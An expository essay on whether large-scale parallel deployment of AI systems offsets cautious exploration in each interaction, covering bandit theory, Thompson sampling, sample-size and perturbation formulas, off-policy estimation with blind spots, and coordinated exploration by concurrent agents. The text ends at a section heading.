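# Whether Massive Parallel Deployment Offsets Cautious Exploration in Each Interaction

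## The argument and the concepts behind it

Many AI systems improve by learning from the people who use them. A recommender shows a new video to some viewers and records who watches it; a coding tool displays a suggestion and records whether the programmer accepts it. This learning requires *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome, even though another action is expected to do better now. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence. The study of how to balance the two grew out of medicine. In 1933 W. R. Thompson proposed a method for dividing patients between two treatments while learning which worked better, and in 1952 Herbert Robbins gave the general problem its first definitive form. It is now called the "multi-armed bandit" problem, after a gambler at a slot machine with several levers.

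Exploration burdens current users to benefit future ones. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Companies therefore keep their experiments on any one customer small or rare. It is disputed whether that caution slows learning much when a system has millions of users.

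### The argument in its strongest form

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If Tab answered one request in 10,000 in some new way, a programmer who makes a hundred requests a day would see the new answer about once every hundred days. Across all users, Cursor would collect 40,000 trials in one day, enough to measure the new answer's acceptance rate to within about half a percentage point.

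If chance alone decides which programmers get the new answer, those who get it resemble those who do not. As the numbers grow, differences between individual users cancel out and the effect of the new answer remains. Each *instance* (one running copy of the system, serving one user or task) can therefore stay close to the best known behaviour while all the instances together explore a great deal.

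Another point in the argument's favour is that experiments lower quality only on the small share of traffic that carries them, while a discovery raises quality everywhere. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a video recommender that explores up to about a million fresh uploads with at most 2% of its traffic and uses what it learns on the rest. Its designers concluded that the gains far outweighed the losses. However, they had to double the exploring share from 1% to 2% when they enlarged the system's graph, so the exploration rate still mattered despite the heavy traffic.

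Theoretical results also support the argument. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) analyses ε-greedy, a rule under which the system picks an action at random in a share ε of interactions and takes its preferred action in the rest. The ε that gives the paper's performance guarantee shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of interactions. With a thousand times as many interactions, ε is therefore about a tenth as large, but the system still makes about a hundred times as many random picks. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) shows that a large marketplace can find its best payment level using "vanishingly small perturbations" of what it pays each supplier.

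Some forecasts of AI progress use similar reasoning. For example, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training.

### One assistant, two ways of answering

A simplified coding assistant is enough to fix the vocabulary. It has a familiar way of answering, which completes the current line, and an untried way, which rewrites the whole function. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an answer in each situation. Its *reward* is a number attached to each outcome, here 1 if the programmer accepts and 0 otherwise. (Real rewards are fussier. In the simplified version that the Tab post by Jackson and colleagues gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing, so that speaking up pays only when the chance of acceptance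 exceeds 25%.)

*Regret* is the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. If θ stands for an answer's true acceptance rate, then

Regret after T requests = sum over the T requests of (θ of the best answer − θ of the answer chosen).

If programmers accept the familiar answer 60% of the time and would accept the untried one 70% of the time, an assistant with Tab's traffic that never tries the second answer loses 40 million acceptances a day. If they would accept the untried answer only 50% of the time, trying it 40,000 times a day loses about 4,000 acceptances. Theorists like regret because it measures both mistakes on the same scale, but this can also mislead, since a deleted project and a mildly annoying suggestion differ in regret only as much as they differ in reward.

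The assistant sees the outcome of the answer it gave but learns nothing directly about the other. A *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the best record so far, can therefore get stuck on the worse option. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which one option always pays ½, and the other pays 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy tries each option once and then acts greedily. With probability ¼, the better option pays 0 on its only trial, and the policy never returns to it. Adding instances doesn't fix this if they all pool their data and act greedily on it, because they all rely on the same unlucky record.

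### Thompson sampling, step by step

Thompson's method avoids the trap by acting on a random draw from current beliefs. *Thompson sampling* means drawing one plausible model of the world and acting as if it were true. For the assistant the procedure, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, set it out for successes and failures, goes like this:

1. For each way of answering, keep a belief about its true acceptance rate in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Starting from complete ignorance, s acceptances and f rejections give Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Its average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and it narrows as the counts grow.
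2. Draw one number at random from each curve.
3. Give the answer whose number came out higher.
4. If the programmer accepts, add 1 to the first parameter of that answer's curve; if not, add 1 to the second. Leave the other curve alone.

The number drawn in step 2 is a plausible success *rate*, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing it with a simulated success or failure.

Suppose the familiar answer has been accepted 600 times in 1,000 showings. The belief about its acceptance rate is then Beta(601, 401), and nearly all draws from it land between 0.57 and 0.63. The untried answer has no record, so the belief about its rate is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and a draw can land anywhere between 0 and 1. If the draws are 0.61 for the familiar answer and 0.83 for the untried one, the assistant gives the untried answer. If the programmer rejects it, the belief becomes Beta(1, 2), which gives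 more weight to low rates, so the next draw will probably be lower.

The untried answer wins 40% of the time. Its draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so it beats the familiar answer's draw, x, with probability 1 − x, and x averages 0.6. The table shows how that share changes as evidence about the untried answer comes in, with the familiar answer's record held fixed.

| Record of the untried answer | Belief | Share of requests that get it |
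|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 40% |
| 1 acceptance | Beta(2, 1) | 64% |
| 1 rejection | Beta(1, 2) | 16% |
| 10 acceptances in 20 | Beta(11, 11) | about 18% |
| 100 acceptances in 200 | Beta(101, 101) | under 0.5% |

Each of these shares is also the probability, given the data, that the untried answer is better. This is because the pair of draws has the same distribution as the belief about the pair of true rates, so the chance that the untried answer's draw is higher equals the probability that its true rate is higher. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, summarise the method as playing each option according to its probability of being the best. The same rule applies to more than two options. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, another 400 in 1,000 and a third 2 in 5. Thompson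 sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. An ε-greedy policy would split its random trials evenly and waste many of them on the option with 400 successes, which is almost certainly not the best.

Thompson sampling therefore explores widely when it has little data and becomes cautious only after it has learned. None of the four steps caps the share of users who receive something new. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step, and 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. An assistant that started from a flat belief and updated on that schedule would give the untried answer to ten million or more of them before it had learned anything. Thompson sampling at scale is thus a different proposal from "millions of tiny perturbations", and results about one don't automatically apply to the other. Agrawal and Goyal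 proved that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with time, but their proof is for a version whose beliefs alone determine how much it explores.

A pessimistic starting belief would reduce early exploration. If Beta(1, 9) replaces the flat curve, as though eight programmers had already rejected the untried answer, that answer's opening share drops from 40% to about 3 requests in 10,000. But this caution assumes that new answers are usually bad, and Russo and colleagues found in simulations that a starting belief out of line with the facts raises regret and delays learning. Designers can also choose to explore more at the start. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot speech system, deployed live in a public setting, that also used Beta beliefs but began with a short phase of equal allocation to guarantee every option a minimum of exposure.

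Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, make the mechanism explicit by rewriting the two-option method as an optimisation. In this version, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about which option is better limits greedy choices. That uncertainty sets the amount of exploration, and there is no separate term for the risk to the person affected by the choice.

Directing trials towards uncertainty can still bring large gains. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on choices between pairs of responses. For each prompt, their method generated sixteen responses and requested a choice between the two for which the reward model's prediction was most uncertain. Combined with continuous updating, this method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance a conventional method reached with 200,000.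 A simulator built on a larger model supplied the choices, so the size of the gain with human raters is less certain. Still, a tenfold difference in how much feedback two methods need makes the number of interactions a poor measure of exploration.

### Three kinds of caution

People who call a deployed system cautious may mean that it rarely deviates, that it deviates only slightly, or that it never does certain things. Running the system in a large number of interactions affects these three kinds of caution quite differently.

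A system that rarely departs from its preferred action has a low *exploration rate* (ε), the share of interactions in which it does so. Each departure can be as large as the designers choose. If one programmer in 10,000 gets a rewritten function, that programmer gets the entire change and bears all of its risk. The benefit is that the data come directly from the new behaviour, and although they are sparse, heavier traffic makes up for that.

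A system may deviate in every interaction if each deviation is small. The *perturbation size* (δ) is how far a deviation moves an adjustable setting from its usual value. Wager and Xu's marketplace randomly raises or lowers each supplier's payment by a tiny amount, measures how suppliers respond, and uses a model of the whole market to work out from that response whether to raise or lower everyone's payment. The assistant could similarly vary its threshold for showing a suggestion between, say, 24% and 26%. The data would give the slope at the current setting, meaning how quickly results change as the threshold moves slightly, but they wouldn't show what happens when the assistant rewrites whole functions, because a small change in the threshold doesn't test that.

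Raghavan and colleagues cite a proof that a purely greedy policy learns well on average when small random perturbations affect the situations it faces, because varied users then supply the diversity that deliberate experiments would otherwise have to create. This helps the case for cautious systems, though the result concerns differences among users, not small changes in the system's own behaviour.

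The last kind of caution is a prohibition. An *excluded action* is one that the policy never takes, such as running a command that deletes a user's files. Foster and Rakhlin write that "there is no way to learn about the options one does not try", and multiplying zero trials by 400 million still gives zero trials. Robbins had already noted that a procedure aiming for the best long-run average must keep returning to every option. Russo and colleagues describe a partial workaround, a cautious form of Thompson sampling that admits only actions whose expected reward clears a set floor. An action it leaves out at first can come in later if experience with similar actions raises the estimate. That depends on how accurately the model represents which actions are similar, which traffic on the permitted actions may or may not improve.

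### Objections and what there is to establish

There are three main objections. First, the risks are correlated, because instances that run the same *checkpoint* (one saved version of a model's weights) can all fail in the same way at once. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding agent that collects billions of tokens from users of one checkpoint before the next replaces it. Second, users differ. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that online learning has so far worked where millions of users teach a model the same thing, whereas each job and company has its own particulars. Third, even rare severe events become more numerous as the number of trials grows. If each of 400 million daily requests had a one-in-ten-million chance of wrecking a project, an average of forty projects would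 be wrecked every day.

Anyone judging the argument for a particular system first has to find out which kind of caution the system uses, because that determines what the trials can contain. The next step is to count how often the policy takes the specific action in question, which may be in only a tiny fraction of its traffic. That count then has to be reduced to account for dependence between observations. The result is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. In Wager and Xu's illustration, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries that randomises by country has an effective sample size of at most 100.

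It also matters whether a lesson from the pooled data holds for the user who will receive it, and whether the operator could accept the worst plausible outcome as often as the trials would produce it. How the instances divide the work matters too. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy find in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that instances learning together need to adapt to shared data, commit to multi-step experiments and differ from one another. The remaining constraint is time. A *serial round* is one full cycle of acting, observing outcomes, updating the model and releasing it again, and more users do not add rounds. Tab's schedule allows twelve to sixteen rounds a day, even with 400 million requests.

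## Calculating what many cautious trials add up to

The number of exploratory trials a system needs depends on how noisy the outcomes are, the smallest difference worth detecting and how sure the operator wants to be. Traffic affects only how long those trials take to collect. The formulas below assume that trials are independent and users are alike. Real systems usually violate both assumptions in ways that increase the number of trials needed, so the results are best-case figures.

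### Rare deviations

Suppose an assistant handles N requests and gives an untried answer to a random share ε of them. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. If programmers accept an answer at rate θ, then σ² = θ(1 − θ), or 0.21 for a rate of 30%. Averaging m independent outcomes divides the variance by m. The untried answer has εN outcomes and the familiar one has the rest, so

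Variance of the estimated difference = σ²/(εN) + σ²/((1 − ε)N) ≈ σ²/(εN).

The approximation works when ε is small, because the familiar answer's record is then so long that its average contains hardly any noise.

An experimenter turns this into a sample size by choosing two error rates. Testing at 5% significance means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, Δ. To meet both standards, Δ has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates.) Squaring and rearranging gives

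Exploratory trials needed = εN ≈ 7.85 σ²/Δ².

Since ε doesn't appear on the right-hand side, halving it doubles the traffic the test needs and leaves the number of exploratory trials the same.

Suppose programmers accept the familiar answer 30% of the time and the operator wants to detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.21, Δ is 0.003, and the untried answer needs about 183,000 trials. With an exploration rate of 0.1%, the assistant must handle about 183 million requests to produce them. At Tab's 400 million requests a day, that would take eleven hours if every request displayed a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues explain, however, that the model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, but displays a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough. Programmers can't accept or reject suggestions they don't see, so if one request in ten led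 to a visible suggestion, the test would take between four and five days.

| Exploration rate | Requests needed | Time at 400 million a day | Time at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 18 million | about 1 hour | 18 days |
| 0.1% | 183 million | 11 hours | 6 months |
| 0.01% | 1.8 billion | 4 to 5 days | 5 years |
| 0.001% | 18 billion | 6 to 7 weeks | 50 years |

Every row of the table involves about 183,000 exploratory trials, so the total number of acceptances lost is the same at every exploration rate. If the untried answer turns out to be 0.3 points worse, those trials lose about 550 acceptances. If it is ten points worse, a full run would lose about 18,000, though an operator who checked the results along the way could stop after a few hundred trials. A lower exploration rate only spreads the loss over more people and more time. At 0.001%, a programmer who makes a hundred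 requests a day would see the untried answer about once every three years.

An even split between the two answers would finish after 732,000 requests, but 366,000 of them would get the untried answer. Rare deviation needs half as many exploratory trials because its much larger comparison group adds almost no noise. For a company with traffic to spare, it is therefore efficient and also exposes fewer users to the untried answer.

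Eleven hours, however, is enough to settle only one question about one alternative. Because the formula squares Δ, detecting a difference of 0.03 points takes 18 million exploratory trials, or more than six weeks at Tab's traffic and a rate of 0.1%. If the operator divides the exploratory traffic among 1,000 candidate answers, a test that took eleven hours takes fifteen months. A single candidate takes just as long to test if it makes sense in only one request in a thousand. With heavy traffic, an operator can therefore quickly test a few options that apply nearly everywhere, but testing many options or studying unusual situations takes much longer.

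### Small deviations

Now suppose the assistant waits 100 milliseconds before it shows a suggestion. A shorter wait interrupts the programmer and a longer one wastes time, so some delay in between is best. In each interaction the assistant tosses a coin and waits δ milliseconds more or less than usual. The estimated slope is the average outcome with the longer wait, minus the average with the shorter one, divided by 2δ. Each average covers N/2 interactions and has variance 2σ²/N. The difference has variance 4σ²/N, and dividing by 2δ divides the variance by 4δ², so

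Variance of the estimated slope = σ²/(Nδ²).

Halving δ halves the difference between the two groups while the noise stays the same, so the assistant needs four times the traffic for an equally precise estimate. Suppose the operator wants to know how acceptance changes per 10 milliseconds of delay, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. If σ² is 0.21, this takes 21 million interactions with δ at 10 milliseconds, 84 million at 5 milliseconds, and 2.1 billion, or about five days of Tab's traffic, at 1 millisecond.

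The cost behaves differently from the traffic. Near the best delay, a smooth curve is almost flat and looks like a parabola, so the loss from missing the best point by δ is roughly kδ² for some constant k. Multiplying this by the N that gives a slope variance of V, which is σ²/(Vδ²), produces

Total cost ≈ kσ²/V,

and δ has dropped out. If a shift of 10 milliseconds costs 0.02 percentage points of acceptance, then the experiment costs about 4,200 acceptances whether δ is 10 milliseconds, 5 or 1. Here too, greater caution in each interaction spreads a fixed cost more thinly.

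The coin toss also matters when the starting point is not the optimum. Moving every user in the same direction then produces a gain or loss proportional to δ. If half move each way, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the curvature term, kδ².

Factories used this method long before websites did. The statistician George Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that plant staff experiment in the normal course of production, because industry was short of the technical specialists who would otherwise have improved its processes. As Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, quotes him, a factory should generate "product plus information on how to improve the product". For a process with two settings, such as temperature and pressure, Box's procedure runs as follows:

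1. Make the product at the current best settings and at the four corners of a small square around them. One pass through these points is a cycle.
2. Repeat the cycle, and after each repetition estimate how much each setting affects quality.
3. When an effect stands out from the noise, move the centre of the square in the better direction and start again.
4. If no effect stands out, run more cycles, widen the square or try other settings.

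More cycles raise N in the slope formula, and a wider square raises δ. Because δ is squared, doubling the width improves precision as much as running four times as many cycles. Box still kept the square small because a factory has to sell what it makes during the experiment. Torbeck (2012) explains in *Tools in Waiting* that the large amount of data compensates for the small size of the changes.

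Varying several settings in the same runs makes the method more efficient, because every run contributes to the estimate of every slope. But a complete design for k settings needs 2^k combinations, or 1,024 for ten settings. In Rutten's simulations, designs that used only a selected fraction of the combinations reached the optimum with far fewer measurements. The simulations also suggested that a series of small moves can work with less statistical power than a single decisive experiment, so an operator who adjusts often may not need the 80% assumed above. In a physical test, a variant of Box's method cut the energy use of a badminton-playing robot by 5% compared with the existing energy-saving controller.

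Rutten also says that the method improves a process but may not find the best one. If the process starts near a minor peak in performance, small steps lead to the top of that peak and no further. Rutten therefore recommends searching widely offline first, then using online changes for fine-tuning. Many factories never experimented online. According to Torbeck, managers who had spent years bringing a process to an acceptable level would not let floor operators experiment with it, even when that level was poor.

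### Small payment changes in a large market

Box's factory perturbs one process at a time, whereas the platform that Wager and Xu study can perturb the pay of thousands of suppliers, such as drivers, on the same day. A coin toss determines whether each supplier receives p + ζ or p − ζ per job, where ζ corresponds to δ. The platform then compares how many suppliers in each group choose to work.

That comparison measures how a supplier responds when only their own pay changes. To set p, the platform needs the response when everyone's pay changes. A general rise attracts more suppliers, who share the same demand, so each gets fewer jobs and the rise becomes less attractive. Wager and Xu correct for this by dividing the measured response by 1 + R, where R combines how sensitive suppliers are to pay with how sensitive each supplier's workload is to the ratio of demand to supply. If R were 0.5,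 the response to a general change would be two thirds of the measured one. When demand far exceeds supply, R is close to zero and the correction is small. The platform then moves p in the direction that increases profit and repeats the procedure the next day.

Wager and Xu prove that in a market of n suppliers, the estimated slope still converges on the true one if the shifts shrink in proportion to n^(−α), for any α between 0 and 0.5. The formula for small deviations explains the limit of 0.5. If δ² shrinks as n^(−2α), the variance of the slope is proportional to 1/n^(1 − 2α), which falls as the market grows only if α is below 0.5. At 0.5, the smaller shifts would cancel the benefit of the extra suppliers.

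Wager and Xu's cost theorem bounds the profit lost through randomisation at Cζ² per supplier per period, where C is a constant and ζ is small. The loss arises because suppliers who draw the higher payment are more likely to turn up, so the platform pays slightly more per job on average without serving extra demand. The loss per supplier approaches zero as ζ shrinks, and Wager and Xu conclude that a large platform can estimate slopes almost "for free".

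The phrase needs a qualification, because the bound is per supplier. If α = 0.25 and a market grows from 10,000 suppliers to a million, the shifts become about a third as large and the cost per supplier falls tenfold. But because there are a hundred times as many suppliers, the total cost rises tenfold, while the variance of the slope falls tenfold. Each unit of precision therefore costs the platform the same as before, as the formula for total cost implies, but the platform can now easily afford it because its revenue is a hundred times larger.

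Extra suppliers also don't remove the need for repeated rounds. Weather and public events change demand for everyone at once, so even a platform with infinitely many suppliers would observe only one set of demand conditions per day. In Wager and Xu's analysis, the bound on the squared distance between the learned payment and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of days, and a larger market doesn't speed this up.

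The alternative method gives every supplier the same payment on a given day and varies it between days. The effect of pay is then hard to separate from the effect of the weather unless the changes in pay are large. The alternative's cumulative regret grows at least as fast as the square root of T, whereas that of the individual coin tosses grows only as the logarithm of T. Across 1,000 simulated runs of 200 days, average regret during learning was 0.025 with the coin tosses and 0.57 with the best version of the alternative. The simulated market followed the model that the coin-toss method uses for its correction, so these results show the method's advantage when that model is right.

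The approach works only if the platform knows how the market matches jobs to suppliers, suppliers affect one another only through the total supply, and their willingness to work changes smoothly with pay. The guarantee of fast convergence also requires profit to have a single peak. Wager and Xu give vaccination as a case where the approach fails. A trial that randomises individuals can measure how a vaccine changes a recipient's own risk, but not how that person's risk would change if fewer neighbours were infected, because someone who doesn't respond to the vaccine may still benefit from other people's immunity. To measure that second effect, researchers have to vary the vaccination rate between whole communities. A marketplace avoids this difficulty because suppliers care about their expected income, whatever makes it change.

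### Where a slope stops being informative

A slope describes only settings near the current one. Suppose programmers can't tell a delay of 60 milliseconds from one of 200, but suggestions that arrive within 50 milliseconds feel instantaneous and are accepted much more often. An assistant that varies its delay by 10 milliseconds around 100 will measure a slope of zero. With more traffic, it will measure zero more precisely, and its operator will become more confident that the delay is already right. If the operator also shrinks the deviations as traffic grows, which Wager and Xu's scaling permits, the system will search an ever narrower range.

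Box's procedure deals with this by widening the square when no effect appears. Widening it gives up the protection of small deviations, because the next shift may cross a harmful threshold as easily as a beneficial one.

Some theoretical results use small deviations from a known baseline to draw conclusions about actions far from it. They assume that reward is a linear function of the action, so whatever the learner finds near the baseline holds at any distance from it. *Conservative linear bandits* are one such model, in which the learner must never fall far below the baseline. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward of the chosen action in every round to be at least a fixed fraction, say 95%, of the baseline's. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same condition.

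Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply this to a network of N cooperating agents, which makes it one of the closest theoretical counterparts to the argument for parallel deployment. Until the agents have enough data, they play the baseline action mixed with a small random component whose size is proportional to the loss that the condition permits. Later they choose the most promising action among those that almost certainly satisfy the condition. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that cooperation reduces regret by a factor of √N and that the condition adds only lower-order regret, which becomes negligible relative to the rest in the long run.

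Both findings support the argument, but their scope is narrow. All the agents play the same action in a given round, so a larger network measures that action with less noise but doesn't try more actions. "Lower-order" also applies to a long horizon with a fixed permitted loss. If the operator halves the permitted loss, the random component halves too, each cautious round yields a quarter as much information, and the opening phase becomes at least about four times as long. The condition also limits only the expected reward, so an action that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous can satisfy it.

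### Actions with little or no probability

A system that records its random choices can use them to answer questions it didn't have in mind at the time. *Off-policy estimation* means using data collected under one policy to predict how another would perform. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, corrects for how often the old policy took each action:

Estimated reward = average of (new policy's probability ÷ old policy's probability) × observed reward.

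If the assistant gave a particular answer to one request in 1,000 and the new policy would always give it, each recorded outcome of that answer counts 1,000 times.

Reusing exploratory data in this way partly solves the problem of testing 1,000 candidates. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which presents Microsoft's Decision Service, calls it "exponentially more efficient" than separate tests. Suppose there are two possible answers and 1,000 candidate rules for when to give each. Limiting false alarms among so many comparisons roughly triples the trials per test, from 183,000 to about 560,000, so separate tests would need about 560 million exploratory trials. If the assistant picks between the two answers at random, about half of its choices agree with any given rule, so a shared log of 1.1 million trials is enough to test all 1,000. The saving depends on having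 few possible answers. With 10,000 of them, only one random choice in 10,000 would agree with a given rule.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a large live experiment of this type on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing uses thresholds to decide which advertisements appear prominently and which go to the side of the page. For five weeks, it multiplied these thresholds by a random number averaging 1 on part of its traffic, and the researchers recorded 22 million result pages. They used these records to estimate what would happen if the thresholds were 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results from pages that actually had the lower thresholds. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but did not significantly affect clicks or revenue per page.

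The experiment supports the claim that a busy service can explore with little harm to users or revenue. Neither reacted much to the deviations, though these weren't tiny: 95% of the multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74, and roughly three pages in ten had thresholds at least 30% away from normal.

Reweighting becomes unstable as the old policy's probabilities approach zero. If the assistant gives an answer once in ten million requests, 183 million requests contain about 18 trials of it. At an acceptance rate of 30%, five or six of these succeed, and each success moves the estimated rate by more than five percentage points. This instability comes from the same shortage of data that the formula σ²/(εN) describes, and no reweighting formula can make up for it. The ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the instability grows exponentially with the number of steps.

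Some exploration rules give every action a nonzero probability but still exclude some in practice. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes one called SoftMax, which multiplies each action's score by a chosen parameter and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. If the parameter times the gap between two scores is 20, the lower-scoring action has a probability of about one in 500 million. At 400 million requests a day, it gets less than one trial a day, and 183,000 trials would take about 600 years.

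An operator can check whether more traffic would help. The Bing researchers discarded the records with the most extreme weights and then calculated the most that the discarded part could have contributed. This separates two sources of uncertainty. The first is having too few records, and it shrinks as more arrive. The second is settings the experiment hardly tried, and it remains until someone changes the experiment. In the Bing data, the uncertainty from the second source grew sharply as soon as the hypothetical thresholds left the range the random multipliers had covered.

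When an action has exactly zero probability of being tried, the estimate becomes biased, not just noisy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls these untried actions "blind spots" and shows that even infinite data wouldn't remove the error they cause. Inverse propensity scoring counts only actions that appear in the records, so it implicitly gives all others a reward of zero. In the paper's example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. Suppose the bad policy spends 60% of its probability on untried actions that each earn −1. The estimate omits the −0.6 those actions contribute, so the bad policy also appears to earn −0.1, and a learner could pick either policy however much data it has.

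Caution tends to create such blind spots. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that operators are likely to give zero probability to actions they expect to perform poorly, to protect users during data collection. The learner then has no data on how poorly those actions perform.

They tested three remedies on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, which they converted into logs of choices and rewards. They created blind spots by setting every probability below 1% to zero.

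- Forbidding all untried actions removed the bias but performed badly, probably because it often ruled out the best action, and it benefited least from additional data.
- Filling the gaps with predicted rewards worked well when the prediction model was good. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave that model fewer input features, accuracy fell substantially. Assuming the worst possible reward for every untried action was safer, but results levelled off as data grew.
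- Limiting how much probability the new policy may place on untried actions worked well on both datasets and didn't depend on a prediction model. It is the remedy they recommend.

All three help a learner work with missing information without supplying it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) supplies it by pairing the logs with live exploration of the actions they lack. An operator who does this no longer excludes the action and is deviating rarely again. In the example of the 0.3-point difference, the new action then needs 183,000 trials like any other.

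## Choosing how parallel instances randomize

The sample sizes calculated so far are for an operator who has already chosen which untried answer to test. If instances choose their own experiments, they may all choose the same one. A million trials of one answer measure its acceptance rate only about 2.3 times as precisely as 183,000 trials do, and they provide no data on the other candidates. Instances can also waste trials by abandoning an experiment before it yields a result. How much N instances learn therefore depends on how each one randomizes, and it can be far less than N times what one instance would learn.

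### Adaptivity, commitment and diversity

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy study teams of agents (called instances here) that start with the same beliefs, act at slightly different times and share every observation immediately. Each agent gets one attempt at a task with several steps. They argue that such a team explores efficiently only if it has three properties. *Adaptivity* means that each agent uses new data as soon as any agent collects it. *Commitment* means that an agent carries through a sequence of steps even when it learns something useful only at the end. *Diversity* means that the agents divide the possible experiments among themselves.

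Two toy problems show what happens when a property is missing. The first, the bipolar chain, is a row of 100 positions. Every agent starts in the middle and has 150 steps. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, but the agents don't know which is which. Each step along the way carries a penalty of 1. When the first agent reaches either end, the whole team learns which end has the reward. Agents heading for the wrong end still have time to turn round and reach the right one.

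In the simulations, adding agents did not reduce average regret when each agent used the obvious form of Thompson sampling, which redraws a plausible model before every step. The two possibilities are equally likely, so each draw amounts to a coin toss, and an agent that has just stepped left may step right next. Walking straight to an end takes about 50 steps, but an agent that tosses a coin at each step needs about 2,450 on average. Only about one agent in 10,000 would get there within 150 steps.

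Redrawing at each step does no harm when a task has only one step, as when an assistant offers a single suggestion. It matters for a coding agent that has to change several files before the tests pass. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each of ten steps to decide whether to follow an unusual plan. It will complete the plan once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it tosses the coin only once, at the start, it will complete the plan in half of its attempts on average.

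In the second problem, the parallel chains, each agent picks one of ten corridors, cannot switch afterwards, and receives its reward at the end. The agents expect the same average reward from all ten but are slightly more uncertain about some. A popular alternative to Thompson sampling, the *upper confidence bound* or UCB, scores each option by the highest value it could plausibly have and picks the top score. UCB contains no randomness, so agents with the same data all enter the most uncertain corridor. Later agents try a second corridor only after enough others have reached the end of the first. In the simulations, UCB needed 100,000 agents to match the average regret that randomizing agents reached with 100.

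Under a third simple rule, each agent draws one model at the start and follows it to the end. This provides commitment and diversity, but once an agent has started, it learns nothing from its peers.

| Rule | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one model at the start and keep it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redraw a model at every step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimistic rule (UCB) | Yes | Yes | No |
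| Seed sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Seed sampling, step by step

Seed sampling, the method in the last row, separates the random part of an agent's judgement from the part that depends on data. For one unknown quantity with a bell-shaped belief, it works like this:

1. Before the task begins, each agent draws a random number z, its seed, from a standard normal distribution and keeps it until the task ends.
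2. The team maintains one shared belief about the quantity, with mean μ and standard deviation s.
3. Whenever an agent has to act, it calculates its own estimate, μ + sz, and acts as if that were the truth.
4. The team updates μ and s with the outcome, and every agent recalculates its estimate using its old seed.

When there are several unknown quantities, each agent has one seed per quantity, and a matrix replaces s. The agents' estimates have the same spread as the shared belief, so each agent is still doing Thompson sampling, except that its estimate changes only when the data change.

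Suppose a team of coding agents is unsure whether a new way of organising its work helps. Its belief about the gain has a mean of 0 points and a standard deviation of 10. An agent with a seed of 1.5 estimates a gain of 15 points and tries the new way. An agent with a seed of −0.8 estimates a loss of 8 points and stays with the old one. Results then move the mean to 3 and shrink the standard deviation to 2. The agents now estimate gains of 6 and 1.4 points, so both use the new way. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the agents' estimates converge, whatever their seeds.

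In the bipolar chain, each agent's random seed determines whether it goes left or right, so about half the team goes each way. When the first agent reaches an end, everyone heading the wrong way turns around. No dispatcher has to assign experiments, which is convenient for a system with millions of instances.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy also tested a harder problem, in which 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. The optimistic rule, which lacks diversity, incurred 49.9% more regret than seed sampling. Redrawing at every step, which lacks commitment, incurred 191% more. In the parallel chains, lack of diversity did more harm, and redrawing did as well as seed sampling because the corridors kept agents on course. An operator therefore has to consider the task to decide which weakness matters.

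In all these simulations, the agents began with accurate beliefs about how rewards were distributed, and the problems were small enough for them to calculate the best plan exactly. Any large language model requires approximation, and the same paper left seeding methods for that case to later work.

### How regret falls as agents are added

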